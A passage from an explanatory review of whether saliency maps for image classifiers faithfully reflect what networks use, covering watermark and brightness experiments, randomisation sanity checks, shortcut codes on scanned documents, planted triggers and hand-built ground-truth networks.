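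The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while the difference between class-linked and balanced training explained only 2% or 3%. The maps assigned the watermark the most importance for models trained without watermarks. Treating these maps as evidence of a learned shortcut would therefore have most strongly implicated the models that couldn't have learned it.

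However, the 3% figure understates the effect of training, because half the photographs behind it have no watermark, and training makes little difference to their scores. For the watermarked cats alone, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that the difference between class-linked and balanced training explains about 11% of the variation in scores for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. The effect is still too small to diagnose a shortcut in practice, because an auditor usually has one model and no balanced version to compare it with.

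Clark, Oliveira and colleagues conclude that salience is the main cause, but accept that informativeness and novelty may contribute. They also describe the maps as largely independent of the model, which fits the table less well. For the same cats, LRP-αβ gives 1.77 with one set of models and 3.18 with another, whereas an edge filter's output depends only on the photograph. Clark and colleagues also found in their earlier benchmark of T and L shapes that networks with different architectures could produce vastly different maps. The model does affect the map, but its effect doesn't show whether the watermark was informative.

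### Brightness and colour encoding

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues then repeated the watermark experiment with the colour code reversed, so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained models were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the class-linked and balanced models. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

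The formula for integrated gradients explains much of this reversal:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

Here $x$ is the image, $x'$ is the baseline and $f$ is the class score. The first factor is the pixel's distance from the baseline, which is normally an image of zeros. Under the usual code, zero is black, so a light watermark is far from the baseline and gets larger scores. Under the reversed code, zero is white, so the same watermark is close to the baseline. The two maps therefore compare the photograph with different reference images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a zero baseline as almost always wrong for images and recommends a blurred or average image instead. The baseline isn't the whole explanation, because LRP-αβ also uses the pixel values and its map did not reverse.

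A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs. It used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, coded by hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the class-linked version, half the animal pictures were darker than normal and half the vehicle pictures were lighter. In the balanced version, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter was lighter. Models trained on the class-linked version had an AUROC of 0.97 on class-linked data but 0.64 on balanced data, so they relied heavily on lightness.

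If the maps followed this reliance, they should have given the lightness channel more importance in the class-linked models. But for four of the five methods, the channel's share of importance depended mainly on the test image, rising for brighter images and falling for darker ones, whichever training set the model had. For the class-linked models, a darker image was evidence for "animal" just as a lighter one was evidence for "vehicle", so the fall in importance for darker images poorly describes what they had learned.

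Deconvolution was the exception. Its scores for lightness did not noticeably change with brightness in the balanced and normal models, but they rose for both darker and lighter pictures in the class-linked models. Someone looking for a shortcut would want this difference, but deconvolution showed no such advantage with watermarks.

### Does the output respond to the watermark?

Both experiments test whether important parts are informative about the label. Under the functional standard, the models trained on images without a watermark may still use it. A detector for whiskers or the edge of an ear could respond to the strokes of a letter, and these models were never trained to ignore lettering.

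The AUROC scores suggest that this happened. The models trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.85 when half the cats and half the dogs had a randomly placed watermark, so the watermark must have changed the outputs enough to alter the ranking of some cats and dogs. The balanced models' score fell only from 0.89 to 0.88, and the watermark also had the least importance for them in every row of the table. The high importance scores in the last column may therefore be correct, even though they are not evidence of a shortcut.

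AUROC is only an indirect check, because it depends on how the dogs rank against the cats. If a watermark raised every dog and cat score by the same amount, the ranking on a fully watermarked test set would not change. A direct test would add the watermark to one photograph at a time, record the change in output, and compare that change with the watermark's importance in the map.

RIW is poorly suited to that comparison because it discards the signs of the scores. Suppose a pixel on one side of a letter's stroke scores $+3$ and a pixel on the other side scores $-3$. Together they contribute nothing to the class score, but RIW counts both as important. A map can also correctly give a watermark negative scores when the watermark counts against a class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) used photographs of faces in which bolder watermarks usually accompanied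 smiles. In signed LRP maps, a bold watermark had a positive score for "smiling" and a negative score for "not smiling". Taking absolute values would make these opposite effects look the same.

The 2019 experiments also contain evidence that maps can follow the model. The map for the network that did not use the horse tag did not highlight the tag, even though it was just as visible in the network's input as in the Fisher vector classifier's. Lapuschkin and colleagues made the network's map using LRP-αβ with the same settings as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues.

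Another case from the same work involves a region with almost no visible structure. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers extended rectangular photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. On aeroplane pictures, this usually produced strips of plain blue sky, where an edge detector would have found nothing. When the researchers sorted the network's maps into clusters, they found a group of aeroplane pictures whose maps marked the padding as important. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

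Because these examples were selected, they can't show how often LRP succeeds, but they do show that salience is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. The watermark experiments are therefore strong evidence that a highlighted part need not be informative, but much weaker evidence that the output need not respond to it.

### Randomising the network

Researchers already suspected before the watermark experiments that some saliency maps do little more than detect edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the new maps with the original. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those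 of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every layer was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector. A viewer might find such a map convincing because people would expect a bird classifier to use the edges of the bird.

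Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that has a single layer. It slides one three-by-three filter over a greyscale image, replaces negative responses with zero and adds up the rest. The derivative of its output $S$ with respect to a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{p+d}$$

Here $p$ is the pixel's position, and $d$ runs over the nine offsets from that pixel to itself and its eight neighbours. The filter's weights are $w_d$, and $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, the filter responds the same way everywhere, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge, some responses are positive and others are not, so the derivative changes. This happens with random weights too, so edges can appear in the map of an untrained network. The argument covers a single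 layer, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks.

In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when pixels were ranked by signed score, the correlation between the rankings before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

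Sundararajan and Taly (2018), developers of integrated gradients, disputed the interpretation in *A Note about*, which responded to an earlier version of the work that used handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in such an image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients must give these pixels a score of exactly zero, so maps from any two networks agree on most pixels. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, close to the 0.42 they got by multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers.

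The explanation is convincing, but people usually look at maps of absolute scores. These maps show the digit whether the network is trained or random, so the viewer cannot tell which network produced them. Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown that attribution methods are trustworthy, and they call for more careful ways of drawing the scores.

The test remains influential. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends it for every image method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that some methods are insensitive to a model's parameters. The survey recommends attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but not as the only evidence for an explanation of a model's internal computation.

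Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Several of them helped develop LRP, which does poorly in such rankings. The team blurred the highest-scoring patches of photographs one after another and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP had done worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients on the randomisation test, but the patches they scored highest had more influence on the prediction.

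They give two reasons for the disagreement. First, a noisy map changes a lot whenever anything changes, so an uninformative method can do well in the test, and pure random noise would get an excellent score. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Their theorem implies that if two groups have the same number of activations and one is at least ten times as strong as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to the next unit under random weights.

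Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether the map changes at all. Their second argument is a good defence of maps that change only partly when the top layers are random. It is a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the lowest layers.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defend guided backpropagation differently in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, in which case similar maps would be correct. A fairer test needs pictures that also show something the trained network should ignore.

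They made such pictures by placing two small photographs side by side. One came from a group of five categories that included espresso, the other from a second group that included baboons, and the label depended only on the first. A network trained on these pairs was about 77% accurate. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network. For a random network, and for one trained on ordinary photographs but not on the pairs, it highlighted both pictures. They got similar results with digits beside simple shapes, using one network trained to identify the digit and another trained to identify the shape.

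Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, so their results don't measure how often the method succeeds. But the baboon was equally visible in the images given to all three networks, so an edge detector would have outlined it every time.

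## When does a real influence vanish from the map?

A saliency map can leave blank a part of the image that the model uses. Few people wonder about blank areas, so this error, missed influence, is harder to notice than the opposite one, in which a watermark scores highly without carrying any information about the label. The clearest example of missed influence comes from scanned documents, where classifiers use small printed codes that many maps leave out.

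### A shortcut on scanned documents

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 page scans in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and form. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and the parties stamped identification codes on them. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found codes on 92% of 11,200 sampled pages. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, possibly because the companies filed similar documents together. A classifier that received only features of the codes, such as their position, format and nearest numbers in the training set, was right 69.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

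The codes therefore carry a lot of information about the label. Larson and Leach painted over the codes in white to test whether image models use them. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 90.9% to 87.7%. The accuracy of Donut, a document model that reads the page image directly, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Four general-purpose image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP became slightly more accurate on the same pages, so erasing the codes had not made the pages harder to classify in general.

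But the ResNet-50 didn't need the codes for most pages. When Larson and Leach trained it on pages without codes, it reached 90.2%, only 0.7 points below the original. The codes mattered most on 3,553 test pages that reviewers could not assign to a single category. Erasing the codes lowered the image models' scores by 11.6 to 18.3 points on these pages, but by only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the others. On a typical invoice, the layout and the code both indicate "invoice", so the model's answer often stays the same when either one is removed. A method that hides one region at a time can then miss both, as it did with the model that needed only one of two light pixels.

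### Comparing text boxes with superpixels

Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the same collection and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three categories that it often confused. They masked regions in black and compared several ways of dividing the page, including SLIC, Quickshift, a four-by-four grid, text boxes, and text boxes combined with grids that covered the rest of the page. Text boxes are the rectangles that text-recognition software draws around printed text.

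They used four measures:

- Consistency is the average correlation between the rankings of regions when LIME runs repeatedly with different random masks.
- Fit, or $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that LIME's weighted sum reproduces.
- Insertion starts with a masked page, reveals the highest-scoring regions first, and averages the predicted probability along the way. Higher is better.
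- Deletion starts with the full page and masks the highest-scoring regions first. Lower is better.

| Regions | Consistency | Fit ($R^2$) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
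| Text boxes, rest in a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text wrongly gives the plain grid a deletion score of 0.389 and swaps the deletion scores of SLIC and Quickshift.

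Text boxes alone beat both superpixel methods on all four measures. Telnoff and colleagues think this is because the boxes match the document's structure. But the plain grid, which ignores the layout and cuts through lines of text, had the highest consistency and the second-highest insertion score. Having few regions seems to matter at least as much as following the layout. Telnoff and colleagues also found that consistency fell as the number of regions rose, and text boxes with a 10 × 10 grid were less consistent than SLIC.

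Random error explains much of this. With equal weights, a LIME score compares two averages, each over about half of the $n$ masked images. If the outputs have a standard deviation of $s$, its typical error is about

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $s = 0.3$ and 1,000 masked images, the error is about 0.02. A code that raises the probability by 0.2 will stand out if it has its own region. If the segmentation spreads the same effect evenly over ten regions, each has a true score of 0.02, so their ranks depend largely on chance.

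Extra regions can also make the fit look better than it is. When the grid went from 10 × 10 to 30 × 10, $R^2$ rose from 0.244 to 0.285 while consistency fell from 0.763 to 0.615. The additional coefficients were probably fitting noise.

Quickshift's insertion and deletion scores, 0.080 and 0.073, are little better than those of a random order. A random order would give two about equal scores, because insertion and deletion would pass through the same kinds of partly masked page. Both scores are also low, which means the network gave its original answer very little probability on most partly masked pages. LIME learns from pages like these. Once scattered black fragments have destroyed the other evidence, showing or hiding the code may make almost no difference, even if it matters on the intact page.

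The row in which the rest of the page forms one region casts doubt on the headline result. The text boxes are the same as before, but insertion drops from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rises from 0.031 to 0.359, which is worse than a random order should do. When only text boxes count as regions, the rest of the page apparently stays visible throughout, so the insertion test starts with the margins, ruled lines and blank spaces already in place. This may explain part of the high score.

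### Why SLIC missed the codes

Telnoff and colleagues also checked 60 pages by hand to see where the identification code ranked. When the regions were text boxes, the code was the most important region on 15 pages. When the regions came from SLIC, it was in the top five on only five of those 15. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71. A user who looked only at LIME's usual five regions would have missed the code on those ten pages.

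This comparison favours text boxes, because their results determined which 15 pages were compared. If two methods both make errors, the second will tend to look worse on pages chosen because the first ranked the code highest there. Telnoff and colleagues don't report how SLIC ranked the code on the other 45 pages. A fairer test would erase the code from all 60 pages, select those on which the output changed substantially, and compare both methods there. Still, the rankings from text boxes were very repeatable, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

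The black baseline adds another uncertainty, because masking a code replaces the digits with a black bar on white paper, and the network may react to the bar. The white patches that Larson and Leach used mostly avoid this problem. Their result confirms that ResNet-50 networks trained on this collection use the codes, but not that the code was the most important region on these 15 pages. A quarter of the pages is a large share, given that erasing the codes lowered their network's accuracy by only 3.2 points. Both results can be right, since a code can raise the probability more than any other text box without deciding the answer.

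Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC missed the codes because it merged them with the surrounding background, which diluted their importance. But merging a code with blank paper shouldn't by itself lower the score. If a region contains the whole code and some empty margin, masking it removes the whole code, so the region should get full credit. A viewer might not notice the code inside the large highlighted area, but the area would still rank highly.

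A low rank needs another cause. The region might include other print that counts against the predicted category, so the two effects cancel. Or a border might run through the code, so masking one region leaves some digits legible. On one of the two pages that Telnoff and colleagues illustrate, SLIC did split the code among several regions, but these regions still had noticeable scores. The researchers suggest that the network relied on this code so heavily that its influence still showed after the split.

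Smaller regions reduce merging but increase splitting and random error, so no single region size suits every cue. Text boxes worked well here because the shortcut was a piece of text. They would help much less if the network used the grain left by a particular scanner, which covers the whole page.

### Influences without a location

Researchers can measure the effect of a whole-image property by altering it everywhere in the image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) did this by shuffling patches of each photograph to disrupt local shape, applying a smoothing filter to suppress texture, and converting to greyscale to remove colour. On average, classes kept 62% of their accuracy with texture suppressed, but only 24% with local shape disrupted. For 88% of the classes, the network relied more on local shape than on texture.

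The comparison depends on the strength of each edit, since a stronger filter would have removed more texture. But it gives information that a heat map doesn't. The network relied unusually heavily on texture for some classes, including the Chesapeake Bay retriever. A heat map could highlight the dog's body whether the network used its coat texture, coat colour or outline.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared visible shortcuts with one that is hard to see, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class. Before looking at any saliency maps, they tested whether each model used the cue by adding it to test images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model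 as using the shortcut if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They scored each map by its visual similarity to an ideal map that marked only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. For the tag on hand X-rays, guided backpropagation scored 0.81 and the other methods scored 0.65 to 0.67. For the blurred background, none of the four methods reliably showed the shortcut.

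The blur had a location, because it covered the background. But even if a map highlighted exactly that area, a viewer couldn't tell whether the model was using the background's sharpness or the objects in it. Blur also removes edges, which some of these methods tend to highlight.

Maps for the normal models also highlighted the tag, so the results for the tag are less encouraging than they first appear. On hand X-rays, their similarity to the ideal map for a model with the shortcut ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. On dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the model that used the tag.

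Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who didn't know about possible shortcuts, the median rating for models with a shortcut was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. When people knew which shortcuts to look for, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how strongly a user-chosen concept affects a class.

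*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may be effective at finding unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models trained with and without the shortcut. This can show whether an explanation contains evidence of the shortcut, but like the watermark experiments, it needs a second model without the shortcut.

Detectors of AI-generated images are a more recent example of the location problem. They detect traces left by an image generator, which need not belong to any object. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heat maps placed over these detectors, but notes that several attribution methods beat a random baseline on ordinary object classification. The negative result therefore applies to this task, not to attribution in general. Nor can a map for these detectors be checked by filling a region with generated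 content, because that would add the kind of trace the detector responds to.

A map can also miss part of an influence that comes from several places at once. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) studied features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into many simpler components. One feature, labelled "Despair", responded only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face, but its strongest activation was far from the pills, so a map of that activation would leave out half of the cause. The researchers reviewed the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found that mismatches between where a feature activated and what caused it were rare in early layers but affected about 14% of features in layer 22.

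### Planted triggers

Researchers can also train a network to respond to a trigger that they have chosen, and then test whether a map finds it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 by relabelling a small share of its training images. There were three types:

- Four triggers were small patches. For example, a smiley emoji made the network classify 95.8% of photographs as bullfrogs.
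- Four were visual styles applied to the whole image. Giving a photograph the look of elephant skin produced the answer "ice cream" every time.
- Four were ordinary objects that already appeared in the photographs. A fork produced the answer "cicada" in 30.8% of cases.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on the patch triggers, using 100 photographs and two networks, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They measured the correlation between each map and a mask that marked the patch. Only occlusion, the sliding-square method, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods beat it modestly on average. Every test image contained the trigger, which gave all the methods an advantage that an auditor often lacks.

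The measure is stricter than it needs to be for finding a bug. A map that highlights only the emoji's mouth correlates poorly with a mask of the whole patch, but it could still alert a viewer. The mask can also leave out part of the cause. Two of the four patches each worked on only one kind of object. A green star made the model label wallets as orangutans but was not supposed to affect other objects. That error depends on both the star and the wallet, so a map would be correct to highlight the wallet, but the benchmark would count this against it.

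The test also suits occlusion, because each trigger was a compact patch. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on small features, large features and sets of features. They didn't test attribution on the style triggers, although these were among the most effective. A style covers the entire image, so its mask would have the same value everywhere, and their measure, a correlation with the mask, would be undefined.

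Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used a different check in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They planted triggers in ResNet-18 networks, took an image with the trigger, and replaced the pixels with the highest saliency scores with the same pixels from the clean original. If the map had highlighted the trigger, the network should then stop giving the planted answer. Using pixels from the original avoids filling the image with grey or black patches.

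The researchers compared nine methods on three image collections. With translucent watermarks as triggers, pixel-level methods generally did better than class activation maps, whose coarse grids blur small details. This supports the idea that units much larger than the cue can hide it. The results also depended on whether the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. Doing so helped methods based on plain gradients locate triggers, but made little difference to class activation maps.

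The methods were no better at locating more visible watermarks. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a network can learn a clear trigger with smaller changes to its weights. The result is further evidence that visual salience alone doesn't determine what a map highlights.

### Shortcuts missing from the picture

A map describes one prediction for one image. If a network uses hospital tags but the X-ray has no tag, the map can't highlight one. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by comparing the maps of normal and shortcut models on hand X-rays without tags. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which they would normally call weak. So the shortcut had changed the maps, but no one could tell from the maps that a tag had caused the change.

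Looking at many images makes it more likely that some contain the cue. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that explanations may show a shortcut in only some cases even when the model uses it consistently. Its method combines saliency maps with segmentations and summarises the results across a dataset. This revealed reliance on a shortcut that had little effect on accuracy, so an ordinary performance test could easily miss it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance across a dataset, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models.

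Combining many maps reduces random error, but it can't restore an influence that every map loses for the same reason, such as when two cues in the same block always cancel each other out. Ranking fixed blocks also works better for a tag that usually appears in the same corner than for a patch that can appear anywhere.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that their method revealed patch shortcuts that conventional attribution methods did not. A user may recognise a shortcut more easily after seeing the same patch in several influential training images. But the results are still highlighted regions, so a shortcut based on overall colour or blur could remain just as hard to identify.

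## How can a map be checked against what the network does?

Checking whether a map is right requires knowing which pixels the network used, and nobody knows this for an ordinary trained network. Researchers therefore compare maps with a substitute, such as outlines drawn by people, cues planted in the training images, networks built by hand, or the network's response when they remove pixels. These comparisons support different conclusions, and a map can do well on one and badly on another.

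### Outlines drawn by people

One common test compares the highlighted area with a person's outline of the object. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, used it to compare nine attribution methods on a ResNet-50. On PASCAL VOC, the average IoU was 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.55 for integrated gradients, 0.46 for LIME and 0.40 for Kernel SHAP. The methods also disagreed with each other, and the IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME maps of the same network was often below 0.4.

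IoU measures how closely a map matches the whole object. If a classifier recognises a bird by its beak, a map that highlights only the beak is faithful but scores badly. A wrong map can also score well, for example by highlighting the bird when the classifier relies on the foliage behind it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) treats location scores as a proxy because the evidence a model relies on may not match the annotated region.

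Another of Somani and Prasad's results shows that saliency maps can be turned into much better outlines of objects without adding any information about what the classifier used. They combined several maps and used the result to prompt Segment Anything 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, which produced full object masks. On PASCAL VOC, these masks had an average IoU of 78.4%, close to the 79.4% of a network trained on hand-drawn masks. The classifier had not changed, and the segmentation model had no access to it.

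Medical researchers compare saliency maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. For many conditions on chest X-rays, the maps match these outlines less closely than a second group of radiologists' outlines do, especially when the abnormality is small or has a complicated shape. A poor match could mean that the map misrepresents what the network used, or that the network used something other than the area the radiologists outlined.

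A saliency map can miss a lesion because the map is wrong or because the network was using something else. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) found a way to separate these explanations. Three networks classified 1,345 mammograms of malignant lesions. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell within 5 millimetres of the lesion in 58% of ordinary breasts but only 44% of dense ones, where white tissue can hide a tumour. Adjusting for differences between the cases, such as the type of lesion, removed about half of this gap. Jaheen then filled in each lesion using the surrounding tissue, measured how far the malignancy score fell, and subtracted the average fall for regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. By this measure, the networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed a lesion may have correctly shown that the network was using something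 else.

Location scores also need to be compared with chance, because a large lesion is easier to hit by chance than a small one. Jaheen cites a case in which a fixed map of typical lesion locations scored higher than trained classifiers.

### Cues that a network has to use

In the watermark experiments with cats and dogs, a network could get most answers right without the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, designed training data that rules this out. They took photographs of two similar bird species and gave each one of two new labels at random, with equal probability, so the birds gave no information about the label. They then altered part of every image with the positive label by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue, or adding noise or a watermark.

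In the general version, each photograph keeps its original label with probability $r$. A network that ignores the alteration can't have an expected accuracy above the larger of $r$ and $1-r$, which is 50% for a coin toss. With a coin toss and 200 test images, such a network has less than a one in $10^{43}$ chance of reaching 95% accuracy, so a network that does reach it must be using the alteration.

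Zhou and colleagues measured how much of a map's importance fell in the region $F$ that the alteration could affect:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. They used the same region for unaltered images, because a missing watermark is good evidence for the negative label. If watermarks could appear in two places, $F$ would include both.

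They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, of which 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and expected the share to be close to 100% for these 70. None of the five attribution methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have scored 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. For example, LIME can hide a watermark by masking it but can't create one by masking a clean photograph. SHAP also gave watermarks more importance when they were more visible, although auditors most need help with cues that are hard to see.

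The expected share of 1 is somewhat too strict, because the design proves that an accurate network uses the planted cue but not that every pixel it uses lies inside the altered region. For example, a network might detect a brightened area by comparing it with its surroundings, and a high score for the surroundings would then be correct by the functional standard.

### Equally accurate networks, different evidence

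High accuracy also doesn't show which part of a cue the network uses. A network could recognise a square by its corners, its straight sides or its whole area. Many models can be equally accurate while relying on different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other had a round shape in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still right every time when the researchers showed it only the shapes near the edges, but with only the central shapes it was right half the time, which is no better than guessing. A map that left the central shapes blank would therefore have been faithful, but a benchmark that counted both shapes as important would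 have given it a lower score. The experiment used only two training images, so it doesn't show how often networks ignore useful shapes, but it does show that a network can do so with perfect accuracy.

The same problem affects a more recent benchmark. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks were about 99% accurate, so the researchers assumed that the shape's pixels were the ones that mattered. This is a reasonable approximation, but a map that highlighted only the corners of a square would score lower even if the network used only those corners.

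Another approach is to change one part of an object at a time and treat the network's response as that part's true importance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes this approach as highly faithful to the model's decision process. The result no longer depends on assumptions about what the network learned, but a person still defines the parts, so it can't show which feature of a part matters.

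### A network with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoided the Rashomon effect by setting every weight in their network by hand instead of training it. This establishes which pixels the network uses as well as which it can't use, whereas tests that disconnect part of the image establish only some of the latter.

Their main network finds the most common colour in an image. Each image has a dark grey background with red, green and blue values of (20, 20, 20) and four patches of different colours. The patches are triangles, squares or circles, and about half the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour.

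The network first has to recognise exact colours. Write $[a]_+$ for $a$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the standard operation in such networks. For a whole number $x$, the function

$$H_i(x) = \big[\,[x-i]_+ - [x-i-1]_+\,\big]_+$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 if it isn't. Combining two of these functions gives a detector for one exact number, $N$:

$$E_N(x) = \big[H_{N-1}(x) - H_N(x)\big]_+$$

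For instance, $E_{127}$ gives 1 for 127, because 127 is greater than 126 but not greater than 127. For 128, both terms are 1 and cancel. A pixel with values $(r, g, b)$ matches the target colour $(R, G, B)$ if all three of its values match:

$$C(r,g,b) = \big[E_R(r) + E_G(g) + E_B(b) - 2\big]_+$$

This is 1 for three matches and 0 for two or fewer. Later layers add up the matches for each colour, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Each pixel of the most common colour therefore raises that colour's probability, each pixel of another patch colour lowers it, and background pixels don't affect it.

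Zhang and colleagues could therefore compare each map with the correct pixels. They used the $F_1$ score, which combines precision (the share of the map's importance that falls on the correct pixels) with recall (how fully the map marks those pixels):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A method passed if its $F_1$ was at least 0.5. Whether LIME passed depended on how it divided the image. It failed with regions from the Felzenszwalb algorithm, which groups pixels using a graph. It passed with regions from Quickshift, but failed at a stricter threshold of 0.6. It passed at both thresholds with regions from Segment Anything.

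This is good evidence that segmentation alone can decide whether LIME passes, since the network was the same each time. But the pixels this network uses lie in plain coloured patches whose outlines are clear, unlike those of fur hanging into grass, and this favours segmentation methods that follow visible boundaries. The pass mark of 0.6 is also lenient. Half of each patch is background, so a region that covered a patch exactly would have a precision of about 0.5 and, even with perfect recall, an $F_1$ of only about 0.67. A map can therefore pass when half of the pixels it highlights add nothing to the count.

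The baseline mattered too. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, although the two look almost the same. With the true baseline, every background pixel is already at its baseline value and scores zero. With black, each one differs by 20 in all three colour values, and the colours in between are ones the network was not built for. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the network unpredictable on such colours, to imitate a trained network that meets unfamiliar images. They added channels that respond to any unknown colour,

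$$U(r,g,b) = \Big[1 - \sum_i C_i(r,g,b)\Big]_+$$

where the sum covers the four patch colours and the background, and connected these channels to the counting layers at random. Occlusion, the sliding-square method, also failed with black and passed with the true colour. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, had a different weakness. It found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed only when the researchers ignored signs.

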